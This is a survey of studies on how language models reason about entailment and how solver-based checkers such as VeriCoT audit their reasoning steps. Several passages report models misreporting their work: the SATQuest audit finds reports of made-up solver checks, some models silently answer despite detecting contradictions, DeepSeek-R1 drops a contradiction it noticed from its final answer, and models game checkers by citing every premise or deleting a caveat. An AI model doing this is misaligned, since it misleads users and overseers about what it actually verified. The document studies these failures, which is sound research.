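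GPT-5.4 got 43.9% of the questions right. Of its 101 errors, 99 were "unknown" where the ontology entailed "no", and it never confused "yes" with "no". Qi and colleagues then tried three kinds of follow-up message, each sent up to three times for as long as the answer remained wrong:

| Follow-up message | Correct at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 43.9% |
| The answer is wrong; reconsider | 81.7% |
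| The correct answer, plus a hint about missing facts | 67.2% |
| The correct answer only | 97.8% |

The last message told the model that a reasoning program had verified the answer as "no", not "unknown". The 97.8% therefore measures how often GPT-5.4 accepted a correction, and is no evidence that it could have found the answer itself. Even the generic message tells a model that answered "unknown" that this is wrong, which leaves only "yes" and "no", so with three more attempts it could find the answer by elimination. GPT-5.4 still had 33 questions wrong at the end.

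The poor result with the hint is harder to explain. The hint was a reminder of the open-world reading, which is correct but irrelevant here because the "no" follows from facts that are present. GPT-5.4 still got 59 questions wrong after this message, and it answered "unknown" to 56 of them, although it had been told that the answer was "no". In one response, it argued correctly that the customer could not be a VIP but then answered "unknown". Qi and colleagues suspect that the hint triggered a habit of hedging that overrode the model's argument, but they could not check this without access to the model's internals.

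All 180 questions came from one template, so they are closer to a few questions repeated many times than to 180 separate tests. The pattern reappeared in 18 handwritten questions about insurance and medicine, where GPT-5.4 made four errors, each time answering "unknown" when the correct answer was "no". It did not appear in GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 or MiniMax 2.7 on a separate set of up to 38 questions. GPT-5.4 ran on default settings and took about four seconds per direct answer, compared with 57 seconds at high reasoning effort on Zheng and colleagues' problems. It may therefore have done little reasoning before answering, in which case the 43.9% reflects the setting more than the model's limits.

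Results on ontologies also become outdated quickly. Only a year earlier, Gerber and Eybers (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason with Logic?*, gave several models an ontology with a self-contradictory class, and all but two failed to reason about it correctly.

### Whether a statement entails itself

Every statement entails itself, so the correct verdict on a pair of identical sentences is always entailment. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on such pairs, using sentences from mathematical writing. The first 180 pairs produced one error, in which a model labelled the sentence "We do not include any guiding examples" as neutral with respect to itself. The model's output gave the reason that the two sentences were identical and conveyed the same information, so there was no inference between them. This reasoning seems to rest on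 the assumption that an inference must add something new, which entailment does not require.

A larger run produced 3 such errors in 2,312 pairs, or about one in 770. The test therefore mainly shows that these models could nearly always recognize the simplest inference, even if one of them explained it badly.

The models did worse on another basic test. If one statement contradicts another, the second must also contradict the first, since they can't both be true. In 49 of 495 cases, the models called a pair contradictory in one order but not in the other. Some of these cases may be errors in reading the answers, because a simple script extracted each verdict by counting keywords in the first sentence of the response.

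Models had the most trouble with undetermined pairs. Llama 3 labeled 35% of them contradictions and 16% entailments. Claude 3, the best model on these pairs, still gave one of those two labels to about 15%. A common mistake was to ignore a qualification. For example, one sentence said that a certain nerve "is known to be a Kan complex" in one special case. Models judged that this contradicted "This nerve is not known to be a Kan complex", which doesn't mention the special case.

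### Missing premises

A reliable way to make an entailed claim undetermined is to remove a premise that its proof needs. Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026) did this in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, using Snomed CT, a large ontology of medical terms. For each conclusion, they found the smallest set of axioms that entails it and added axioms that play no part in any proof. They then removed one to four of the necessary axioms and asked o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, whether the remaining axioms were enough to prove the conclusion.

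The model did this well, with an F1 score of about 0.93 regardless of how many axioms were missing, on a set in which half the proofs were complete. Because F1 combines two kinds of mistake, the score doesn't show whether the remaining errors were mostly overclaims (accepting an incomplete proof) or false caution (rejecting a complete one).

Yang and colleagues also asked o4-mini to pick out the remaining axioms that belonged to the proof. Its performance fell by up to 38% as more axioms went missing. The task itself becomes harder, because an axiom's relevance may depend on one that is missing. For example, without "every registered nurse is a clinician" in the hospital premises, a reader trying to prove that Mara is not a contractor would have to guess that rule to see why "Mara is a registered nurse" matters.

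The question in that experiment specified what to look for. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) used a more natural test in *Solving versus Verifying*. They asked six models to calculate the tax due in short cases based on US law, and to return "null" if the facts didn't determine an answer. Four of the models came within 10% of the correct amount on about 90% or more of the unaltered cases. When the researchers removed a necessary figure, such as the taxpayer's income, those four gave the original answer less than 2% of the time and generally returned "null" instead.

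Returning "null" is safe but not very helpful. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) sorts responses to 274 problems with missing premises into five types: silently inventing the missing fact, stating an assumption, declining to answer, giving a conditional answer and asking for the fact. A three-way test can't give credit for the last two. For example, if a model is told that Mara earns $45 an hour but not how many hours she works, it could give the conditional answer that her pay is $45 times the number of hours she works, which the premises entail.

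### Premises that conflict

Conflicting premises create a scoring problem, because in classical logic they entail every claim and its negation. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 open models on a chain of five rules ("if X₀ then X₁", "if X₁ then X₂" and so on), the fact X₀, and a statement that X₂ is false. The researchers asked whether X₅ is true and gave credit only for "Indeterminate". The seven models without a reasoning mode scored at or near zero, mostly because they answered "True". The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%.

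Islam and colleagues acknowledge that "Indeterminate" is a convention of their test, and their prompt didn't include an instruction to use it for conflicting premises. By the classical definition, "X₅ is true" follows from such premises. Models could have answered "True" with or without noticing the conflict, so the low scores don't show whether they noticed it.

The comparison with consistent premises is also flawed, because the correct answer to every question with consistent premises was "True". Most of the models were almost perfect on consistent chains of up to 128 rules, which Islam and colleagues take as evidence that length is not the main difficulty. But a model that answered "True" to everything would have scored 100% on the consistent chains and zero on the conflicting ones, and several of the models without a reasoning mode scored almost exactly that.

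Sadowski and Chudziak's tax cases provide better evidence that models can detect conflicts they don't report. In one case, Alice and Bob file separately, and the researchers added a sentence stating that the two file jointly. GPT-5 mini returned $6,621, the correct tax for the original case. The four most accurate models gave the original answer in 63% to 76% of the cases with a contradiction, and none returned "null" in more than 15%. When the researchers asked the same models in a separate call only whether the facts were complete and consistent, the models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions.

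Using that second call to block answers made all six models decline in 70% to 83% of the contradictory cases. Accuracy on the unaltered cases fell by at most 5.1 percentage points, so the models weren't simply reporting a conflict whenever asked. The answer format may have made the original failure look worse. It allowed only a number or "null", so a model that calculated the tax under an assumption couldn't state that assumption.

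Free-form answers show a similar gap. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, inserted errors into 1,200 mathematics problems, including contradictory premises and mistakes in partly worked solutions. They counted how often 15 models pointed out the error, first unprompted and then with an instruction to check for one. The rate rose from 4.0% to 74.2% for o4-mini, from 11.0% to 57.4% for GPT-4o and from 40.5% to 68.8% for DeepSeek-V3, which had the highest unprompted rate. They didn't test the instruction on the original, sound problems, so it may also cause false alarms that the study didn't measure.

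Conflicting instructions seem to have the same effect as conflicting premises. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), models given two incompatible personas acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses when asked about it directly, but in only 22% of ordinary answers.

In at least one case, the model's written reasoning identifies the contradiction. Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 a problem in which Mariah uses a quarter of a skein of yarn and her grandmother uses half. A skein is 364 yards long, so Mariah must have used 91 yards, but an added sentence states that she used 182. The reasoning returns to the discrepancy several times and includes the words "So that contradicts". It then treats the fraction as probably a distraction and adds 182 to 182. The final response gives 364 yards, describes Mariah's yarn as half a skein, and does not mention the quarter stated in the problem.

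## Audits of where written reasoning goes wrong

In the yarn problem, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning contained a contradiction that its final response left out. A model can also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Suppose the premises are that all cats are carnivores, no carnivore is herbivorous, all carnivores are mammals, and Fae is a cat. Asked whether Fae is herbivorous, a model writes, "Fae is a mammal. No mammal is herbivorous. So Fae is not herbivorous." The answer is correct, but the second sentence doesn't follow from the premises, and a model that relies on it will wrongly conclude that cows are not herbivorous.

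Auditors check the reasoning steps in order and look for the first bad one, because later errors may just be consequences of it. Once a model has written that no mammal is herbivorous, for example, it can validly conclude that cows aren't herbivorous. Counting that as a second error would make the model look worse at deduction than it is. The first bad step also shows where a correction would have helped.

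### Valid steps in the wrong direction

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, automated this kind of audit with PrOntoQA, a set of generated questions. A program built a small chain of classes, such as cats, carnivores and mammals, and wrote a true-or-false question and its proof in very simple English. The simple sentences allowed a second program to translate a model's reasoning back into formulas and check each step. Many questions used made-up words such as "wumpus" so that models couldn't rely on remembered facts.

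The program asked three things about each step:

- Is it valid? A *strictly valid* step uses the same rule as the example proofs, which goes from "all cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a carnivore". A *broadly valid* step needs a further rule, such as joining two general statements to get "all cats are mammals". An *invalid* step doesn't follow, as when a model reverses the first premise and writes "every carnivore is a cat".
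- Is it *atomic*? Going straight from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" is valid but skips a step.
- Is it useful? If the question is whether Fae is herbivorous, "Fae is a mammal" follows from the premises but leads away from the answer. Saparov and He call such steps *misleading*.

The best model tested was a version of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that is now many generations old. On questions with made-up words that needed five steps, 93.2% of its steps were strictly valid, 2.4% were broadly valid and 5.9% were invalid (the published figures add up to slightly over 100%). Most of its incorrect proofs contained invalid steps, but the first departure from the correct proof was usually a valid, misleading step. The model drew a correct but irrelevant conclusion and then often failed to return to the correct path. The longer it stayed off that path, the less likely it was to return.

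Saparov and He counted a proof as correct if acceptable steps led from the premises to the conclusion, even if the model had also written invalid steps, and some correct proofs did contain invalid steps. Across their 48 experiments, the share of correct answers still closely tracked the share of correct proofs, as long as the standard for proofs allowed skipped steps and extra rules. Final answers therefore reflected the average quality of reasoning fairly well on these short problems, although the answer to a single problem could be a misleading sign of the reasoning behind it.

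### Invented edges

Reasoning can also go wrong before the first inference, when a model misstates the question, as can happen in graph coloring. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. The task is to color the vertices so that no edge connects two of the same color.

Take four vertices, numbered 1 to 4, with edges 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–3 and 2–4. Three colors are enough: vertex 1 can be red, vertex 2 green, and vertices 3 and 4 both blue, because there is no edge between 3 and 4. Now suppose a model reasons as follows:

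1. Vertices 1, 2 and 3 all have edges to one another, so they need three different colors, say red, green and blue.
2. Vertex 4 has edges to 1 and 2, so it must be blue.
3. Vertex 4 also has an edge to 3, which is already blue.
4. So three colors are not enough.

Steps 1 and 2 are valid, and step 4 follows from the first three. The only mistake is in step 3, where the model invents an edge. The conclusion is still false, as the coloring with two blue vertices proves.

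With only two colors, the correct answer would be "impossible", because vertices 1, 2 and 3 need three. If a model's proof used vertices 2, 3 and 4 instead, it would rely on the invented edge, but the answer would still be correct.

Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, looked for this mistake in six reasoning models available in May 2025: OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 Mini Beta and DeepSeek-R1. Their main test had 500 graphs with eight vertices and four available colors. Each prompt listed every edge, with one version describing the problem mathematically and another describing friends at a party who didn't want to wear the same color shirt. The models answered each version five times.

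Claude 3.7 Sonnet was wrong on more than 10% of the colorable graphs in the mathematical version and more than 20% in the party version. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made no errors in the mathematical version. For almost every model, the most common error was to say that a colorable graph could not be colored. Invented edges would produce this pattern, since an extra edge can only make coloring harder. Forgotten edges would tend to produce invalid colorings, which were much rarer.

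To find invented edges, the researchers wrote programs that searched the responses for statements that an edge existed and compared them with the graph. They then reviewed by hand the statements that appeared false. The programs could miss some false statements, so the counts are roughly lower bounds. For OpenAI's models and Gemini, the researchers could see only the explanations that accompanied the answers, not the chains of thought. The explanations from Gemini and from o3-mini at high effort were detailed enough to check, but those from o1-mini and from o3-mini at lower settings were not.

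An invented edge doesn't necessarily explain a wrong answer. Heyman and Zylberberg therefore counted how many "impossible" answers would have been correct if the invented edges had been real:

| Model | Version | "Impossible" answers explained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | party | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | mathematical | 33 of 39 (85%) |
| Grok 3 Mini Beta, high effort, 12 vertices | mathematical | 9 of 24 (38%) |
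| Grok 3 Mini Beta, low effort | mathematical | 17 of 143 (12%) |

The share was also low for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At high effort, o3-mini made only two errors on the eight-vertex graphs, so the researchers gave it larger ones with 12 vertices and six colors. Invented edges explained most of its "impossible" answers there. Many responses from other models contained an invented edge but still ended with the right answer, because the graph was uncolorable anyway, the extra edge left a coloring possible, or the model corrected its mistake.

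A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so an invented edge could be a justification added afterwards. Heyman and Zylberberg tested this with the edge that models invented most often, which joined the last two vertices (6 and 7 in the mathematical version, George and Heather in the party version). They generated 400 colorable graphs in which adding that edge would make coloring impossible, as adding 3–4 does in the small graph above. For comparison, they generated 400 colorable graphs with the same number of edges, in which at least one missing edge, but not necessarily that one, would have the same effect.

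For almost every model, error rates were higher on the comparison graphs than on the original colorable ones, and higher again on the graphs that targeted the last two vertices. This test used only the final answers, so it is good evidence that invented edges cause errors. But graphs selected this way tend to have more missing edges that would make coloring impossible if added, so they may be harder for other reasons.

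Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that models may fail to distinguish what was in the prompt from what they have written. The researchers didn't test this idea, and it doesn't explain why the last two vertices are so often involved. Their other suggestion, that models confuse items late in a numbered or alphabetical list, fits that pattern better.

### Fabricated checks and invented rules

Inventing part of the question is only one way to fabricate. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATQuest*, audited responses to problems built from random logical formulas. Each formula was a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", which is true if at least one of its parts is true. There were four tasks:

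- make every clause true;
- make as many clauses true as possible;
- find a set of clauses whose removal makes the rest consistent, with no clause removed unnecessarily;
- find a set of clauses that is inconsistent on its own but becomes consistent if any one of them is dropped.

The audit covered responses from o3-mini, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 to 80 problems, 20 of each type. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the errors, and a human expert checked 10% of the cases. There were four labels, and a response could receive more than one. A *logic error* was a specific mistake in an otherwise honest attempt, and a *loop* was repetition without progress. *Fabricated execution* meant reporting a made-up solver result or check, and an *invented shortcut* meant using a logical rule that doesn't exist.

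The next table gives the percentage of responses with a fabricated execution or an invented shortcut. Difficulty here means the number of decisions a conventional solver made on the problem.

| Solver decisions | o3-mini | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–10 | 10.3 | 51.7 | 65.5 |
| 10–76 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 84.0 |
| 76–903 | 69.2 | 100.0 | 88.5 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that as problems get harder, failures shift from ordinary logic errors to fabrication. Their figures clearly show more fabrication on harder problems, but they are weaker evidence of a shift because they are percentages of all responses, including correct ones. The fabrication percentage would rise with the overall error rate even if the mix of errors stayed the same. The paper doesn't break down logic errors by difficulty.

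Its breakdown by task offers some support. When o3-mini had to make every clause true, 5% of its responses had logic errors and 10% had fabrications. When it had to find clauses to remove, 5% had logic errors and 75% had fabrications. But when it had to make as many clauses true as possible, each appeared in 45% of responses. For DeepSeek-R1, fabrications were already more common than logic errors on the first task, at 65% to 20%. Invented shortcuts were much less common than fabricated checks. They appeared in at most 10% of o3-mini's and QwQ-32B's responses on any task, but in 40% of DeepSeek-R1's responses about which clauses to remove and 30% of those about inconsistent sets.

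Logic errors and fabrications are also hard to tell apart. One of the paper's examples of fabricated execution is stating that a clause is true when it isn't, but a model that had misread the clause would write the same thing. In a separate case study, DeepSeek-R1 began by correctly stating that at least one part of each clause must be true. It later considered the clause "not x₂ or not x₉ or x₆" with x₆ false, and concluded that x₂ and x₉ must both be false, although the rule it had stated requires only one of them to be false.

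### Inferences that models reject in isolation

ProofGrid, the collection of proof tests by Arkoudas and Batzoglou, offers a way to look for this failure systematically. One set of problems uses a minimal proof language, NDL₀, in which every inference has the form:

p from p₁, …, pₙ

Here n is at most 5. Apart from such steps, a proof can only make temporary assumptions and put steps in sequence. For each step, the checker first confirms that p₁ to pₙ are available as premises, current assumptions or earlier conclusions. It then uses a solver to test whether they entail p. The limit prevents a model from citing all the premises at once and declaring the problem solved, which OpenAI's models did before the limit existed.

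The checker also ignores minor mistakes in notation and reports the first substantive error. Tolerating notation mistakes matters more in an easier set of problems, which uses a fuller language with 24 named rules. On that set, a strict checker accepted 60% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs and 84% of GPT-5.2's, while the tolerant one accepted 94% and 98%. One rejected Gemini proof had a sound plan but grouped the parts of a long "and" statement incorrectly. Using only the strict checker would have greatly understated both models' ability at logic.

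Stopping at the first error can hide more serious ones. Arkoudas and Batzoglou examined 30 of GPT-5's NDL₀ proofs that had failed because of notation and found that most also contained a logical error further on.

The NDL₀ set has 300 problems, all with conclusions that follow from their premises. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview proved 72% of them and GPT-5.2 proved 53%. Both did very well on chains of dependencies, where each statement leads to the next. No model reached 40% on problems that require a counting argument across the whole set of premises, such as showing that some premises require more items to be selected than others allow.

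Sometimes a model returned no proof. On one problem, GPT-5.2 wrongly labeled the conclusion as not following from the premises and listed truth values as a countermodel, although no countermodel exists.

When the leading models wrote proofs, many of the errors were elementary. GPT-5.2 inferred A₁₅ from "A₁₆ or A₁₅". Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred A₄ from "if A₄ then A₁₀" and A₁₀, which is affirming the consequent. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one such step from each of the nine best models' 928 proofs with logical errors and asked the model that wrote it whether the conclusion followed. Every time, the model answered that it did not and gave a suitable countermodel. The models also rated the questions as easy, with averages between 1.15 and 1.74 on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5.

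To measure how often a model's proofs conflict with its own separate judgments, Arkoudas and Batzoglou define an *Epistemic Stability Index* (ESI). Let r be the share of a model's proofs that contain a step the model rejects in isolation. Then:

ESI = 1 − log(1 + γr) / log(1 + γ)

They set γ, which controls how heavily the index penalizes small values of r, to 5. A model whose proofs never conflict with its judgments scores 1, and a model whose proofs always do scores 0. For GPT-5.2, r is 58/300, or 0.193, so its index is 1 − log(1.967)/log(6) = 0.62. The results for all nine models were:

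| Model | Problems proved | Proofs with a rejected step | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 58 (19%) | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 61 (20%) | 0.61 |
| o3 | 22% | 79 (26%) | 0.53 |
| Grok 4 | 48% | 82 (27%) | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% | 91 (30%) | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 38% | 114 (38%) | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.1 | 46% | 122 (41%) | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 37% | 160 (53%) | 0.27 |
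| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 161 (54%) | 0.27 |

A random proof by GPT-5.2 has a 19% chance of conflicting with the model's own judgments. Arkoudas and Batzoglou write that the chance is nearly 40%, because they treat the index as a probability. The logarithm in the index is meant to exaggerate small rates of conflict, so the third column is a better guide to how often conflicts occur. Likewise, an index below 0.5 doesn't mean that most of a model's proofs contain a rejected step, which is true only of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

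A model can also raise its score on the index by giving up. o3 scores higher than Claude Opus 4.5 although it proved only half as many problems. o3 sometimes returned an empty proof, which contains no steps to reject. When the index is restricted to incorrect proofs, GPT-5.2 scores 0.38 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.14. In other words, about 41% of GPT-5.2's failed proofs and 73% of Gemini's contained a step that the model would reject if asked.

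Arkoudas and Batzoglou also deliberately corrupted 53 finished proofs and tested whether models could find the errors. GPT-5.2 labeled 91% of these proofs incorrect but located the error in only 64%. DeepSeek-V3 labeled all 53 incorrect, but it also labeled all 247 correct proofs incorrect.

### Misread premises, false rules and lapses

A bad step could come from a misread premise, a false rule, or a failure to apply a valid rule the model has learned. A false rule should produce the same mistake whenever it is relevant, even when someone asks about the inference by itself. No mistake recurred in the 928 questions that asked about ProofGrid steps this way, so false rules probably don't explain those errors. DeepSeek-R1's invented shortcuts in SATQuest are more likely to come from false rules, but nobody asked the model about them separately.

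It is harder to tell a misreading from a lapse. In a proof, a model often refers to a formula by its label, whereas the separate question contains the full formula. When Gemini inferred A₄, it cited premise 16, "if A₄ then A₁₀". The inference would have been valid from premise 15, "if not A₄ then not A₁₀". Gemini may therefore have applied a correct rule to the wrong premise, as Arkoudas and Batzoglou acknowledge. They doubt that such mix-ups explain every case, since Gemini also claimed a contradiction between A₆ and "not A₇". But confusing A₆ with A₇ would explain that error too. Heyman and Zylberberg suspect a similar confusion between high-numbered vertices.

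Arkoudas and Batzoglou attribute these errors to the demands of writing a long proof, which they think stop a model from using what it knows. Their experiment can't establish this because they chose steps the models had gotten wrong, and an occasional random slip would usually disappear on a second attempt, even in the middle of the same proof. Having the models redo each step with the rest of the proof in view would show whether the surrounding proof causes the errors.

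The causes also need different remedies. Asking a model to reconsider a single inference should catch many lapses, judging by how reliably the models rejected their own bad steps. It won't catch an invented edge if the question repeats that edge as a premise, because the inference from that premise is valid. A solver that checks each step must therefore use the original premises, not the model's restatement of them.

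## Checking a model's reasoning step by step with a solver

Early systems that paired a language model with a solver avoided bad inferences by the model by leaving all inference to the solver. The model translated the premises and the claim into formulas, and the solver computed the verdict.

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used a solver suited to each type of problem, such as Prover9 for first-order logic and Z3 for questions from a law school admission test. When the solver couldn't run the formulas, the system fell back on the model's own chain of thought. With GPT-4, it answered 78.9% of FOLIO's questions correctly, compared with 70.6% for chain of thought alone. On PrOntoQA it did worse than chain of thought, with 83.2% against 98.8%. All of GPT-4's PrOntoQA formulas ran, so the lower accuracy probably came from formulas that were grammatical but misstated the problem.

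Pan and colleagues also sent the solver's error messages back to the model so it could repair its formulas. On FOLIO, the share of translations that ran rose from 79.9% to 85.8%, but accuracy on those that ran fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. Error messages can identify syntax errors, but not well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning.

*LINC*, which found the faults in FOLIO's answer key, collects ten translations of each problem, runs Prover9 on each and returns the most common verdict. With GPT-4 on FOLIO, it was about as accurate as chain of thought (72.5% against 75.3%), but it made different mistakes. Its "true" and "false" answers had a precision of 93%, against 81% for chain of thought, and a recall of 60%, against 75%. The translations tended to lose information rather than invent it. In one problem, any person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry has read *Walden*. The formulas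 never stated that Harry is a person, so Prover9 could not conclude that he gains knowledge. Chain of thought also drew conclusions that the premises did not support. In one case, GPT-4 wrote that there was "no evidence" that platypuses are reptiles, and then answered that the statement was false.

### How VeriCoT checks a step

Both systems replace the model's reasoning, so they are little help to someone who already has a written argument from a model and wants to know which of its sentences hold up. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCoT*, describe a checker for that purpose. (Most of them work at Amazon Web Services, which also sells a tool that checks answers against an organization's written policies.)

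In their main example, a document states that a child qualifies for benefits if the child is under 21 and lives with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, Bob. Asked whether Charlie qualifies in 2023, a model reasons:

1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.
2. Charlie is at most 18 in 2023.
3. A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies.
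4. Therefore, Charlie qualifies in 2023.

VeriCoT keeps a list of accepted statements, which is empty at the start, and handles each step as follows:

- A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the experiments, translates the step into a formula, adding new terms to the vocabulary where necessary. If several attempts fail, the step is *untranslatable*.
- Z3 tests whether the list entails the step's negation. If so, the step is a *contradiction*.
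- Z3 tests whether the list entails the step. If so, the step passes.
- If the list entails neither, the model proposes supporting premises from the question, the document or common sense. VeriCoT translates them and discards any that conflict with the list. If the remaining premises and the list together entail the step, it passes. If not, it is *ungrounded*.

The facts about Charlie's birth and home don't follow from an empty list, so the model takes them from the question as a premise. "At most 18" needs a premise from common sense, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth:

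∀x ∀y (age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x))

For Charlie in 2023, the limit is 2023 − 2005 = 18. The rule in step 3 differs from the document's rule but follows from it, because anyone who is 18 or younger is also under 21. Step 4 then follows from the list without a new premise.

If the document contained no rule about children and parents, step 3 would be ungrounded. If step 4 had denied that Charlie qualifies, it would be a contradiction. If step 2 had put Charlie's age at "at most 15", it would be ungrounded, though Feng and colleagues mistakenly write that the checker would report a contradiction. The premise about ages sets only an upper limit of 18, which allows an age of 15 but doesn't establish that Charlie is that young. To find a contradiction, the checker would also need a lower limit, such as a premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus the year of birth minus one.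 The mistake is easy to make because readers know, without being given that premise, that a person born in 2005 was not 15 in 2023.

Whether VeriCoT labels a step ungrounded or contradictory can also depend on when it finds a premise. In one example from ProofWriter, a collection of small sets of invented facts and rules, the model wrote that the mouse eats the tiger and that nothing else eats anything. The premises state that the rabbit eats the dog, which contradicts the model's claim if the rabbit and the mouse are different animals. VeriCoT labeled the step ungrounded because it tests for contradiction before it looks for further premises, and the fact about the rabbit was not yet on its list.

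### What a pass is worth

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on 400 ProofWriter questions, 340 biomedical questions from a contest called BioASQ, and 367 questions about US tax law from a collection called SARA. The first three columns below give their results, in percent, and the last follows from them:

| Test | Chains that passed | Correct answers, passed chains | Correct answers, all chains | Correct answers, failed chains |
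|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 94.1 | 75.8 | 61 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 | 84.3 | 81.4 | 80 |
| SARA | 15.2 | 87.0 | 80.0 | 79 |

The second column, which the paper calls precision, measures the precision of final answers only, so a chain that reaches the right answer through a bad premise counts as a success.

On ProofWriter, 94% of the chains that passed had the right answer, compared with 61% of those that failed. The difference was only about four points on BioASQ and about eight on SARA. Chance could explain both differences, since only about 86 BioASQ chains and 56 SARA chains passed.

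The check also approved only 56% of correct answers on ProofWriter, 26% on BioASQ and about 17% on SARA. Some of the correct answers it didn't approve may have rested on faulty reasoning, in which case it was right to reject the chain.

The most common failure was an ungrounded step. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that models make too many assumptions, and the claim about the mouse and the tiger is a fair example. But a step is also labeled ungrounded when the model that looks for premises misses one that is in the document, so an ungrounded step isn't necessarily a reasoning error.

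The ProofWriter sample contains no questions whose correct answer is "unknown", so the results don't measure how often VeriCoT would stop a model from giving a definite answer about an undetermined claim. An entailment test should be best at catching that error. Part of the sample also uses the closed-world reading, and a chain that correctly relied on it would need an extra premise stating that the list of facts is complete.

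When a chain failed, Feng and colleagues showed the model the formulas and the errors and asked it to revise its reasoning. The pass rate on ProofWriter rose from 45.2% to about 60%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to about 74%. On the other two tests, the pass rate rose by 8 to 12 points and accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points. Most revisions seem to have produced a more acceptable argument for the same answer. About four in five of the newly approved ProofWriter chains had the right answer, compared with 94% of those approved at the first attempt, so a pass after revision was weaker evidence that the answer was right.

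### Assumptions supplied by a model

Without the stage in which the model adds premises, the pass rate fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter and 0.6% on SARA. Nearly every approval therefore depends on statements that a language model selected or made up, and the solver guarantees only that the steps follow from those statements.

Any conclusion will follow if you add the premises needed to prove it. Suppose a model concludes that Mara is not paid hourly, which the four hospital premises leave open. A second model, asked for supporting premises, offers "only contractors are paid hourly". VeriCoT keeps this premise because it is consistent with everything on the list. The conclusion then passes, although it depends on an added premise that the original four don't support.

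In one of the paper's examples, the document in a tax question states that section 3306(c)(1) applies to agricultural labor, and the model claims that the section covers *all* agricultural labor. To support this, VeriCoT adds a premise that anyone who performs agricultural labor is covered. It marks the premise as common sense, although common sense can't establish what a section of the tax code covers. The premise has the same formula as the claim, so the claim passes because it entails itself.

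This chain failed at first because of a different sentence, in which the model noted that there might be jurisdictional implications and that the document gave no information about geographical limits. VeriCoT couldn't translate "might". The model deleted the caveat in its revision, and the chain passed with the assumption about agricultural labor still in it.

As an optional safeguard, VeriCoT uses a language model to judge the premises. The judge accepted 83.9% of the common-sense premises on SARA, 90.5% on ProofWriter and 93.0% on BioASQ. For premises taken from a document, it accepted between 87.3% and 96.4%. These figures are one model's ratings of premises generated by another, and the judge doesn't check whether the document supports the common-sense premises. Even if the ratings are accurate, some premises are unacceptable. If each premise independently had an 83.9% chance of being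 acceptable, three of them would all be acceptable only 59% of the time.

The list of premises is still useful to a person. A tax adviser who sees "anyone who performs agricultural labor is covered" among the assumptions knows which sentence to look up. *VeryTrace* (2026) describes a related approach in which a model sorts reasoning steps into assumptions, deductions, calculations and conclusions, and must list what each step depends on.

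Consistency tests offer less protection than they may seem to. A BioASQ question asks whether connexin hemichannels, a type of pore in cell membranes, can be used to deliver drugs. The model's first argument was that large therapeutic molecules pass through them. VeriCoT reported a contradiction because, under its premises, only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons can pass through a hemichannel, and these large molecules weigh more than that.

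The model's next argument used one kind of hemichannel, Cx43, which according to the document lets in both small molecules and macromolecules. Its premises still set a 1,000-dalton limit for hemichannels and still made macromolecules heavier than that. Because the last step also states that a Cx43 channel exists, the formulas can all be true together only if there are no macromolecules. This version passed Z3's consistency check, which requires only one situation where all the formulas are true, but the size limit still conflicts with the claim that Cx43 lets in macromolecules.

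A step can also pass because its formula is true in every situation. After the failed step about the mouse and the tiger, the model concluded that the mouse is big. VeriCoT translated this as "if the tiger visits the mouse, and the mouse is big whenever anything visits it, then the mouse is big", which would pass whatever the premises were. The last two steps, including the answer that the mouse visits the rabbit, had the same defect, although the revised chain stated its answer outright.

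Two systems guard against empty formulas during training. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) rewards a step only if it is valid, is not true in every situation and adds something to the steps already accepted, and it penalizes contradictions. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) runs a model's formulas through Z3 and discards malformed or vacuous ones before training on the rest.

### Other ways to test the steps

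*FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) also lets a model add common knowledge, but checks what it adds. The model translates the reasoning into a short Python program that lists the explicit claims, definitions, common knowledge and conclusions separately. Z3 first checks that the claims are consistent, and then that the common knowledge doesn't conflict with them. If a conclusion appears among the definitions or the common knowledge, the program reports cheating. Otherwise it tests both the conclusion and its negation against the premises, to distinguish contradicted conclusions from undetermined ones.

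The cheating alarm never went off in Pei and colleagues' experiments. But it checks only for the conclusion itself, so it would miss "only contractors are paid hourly."

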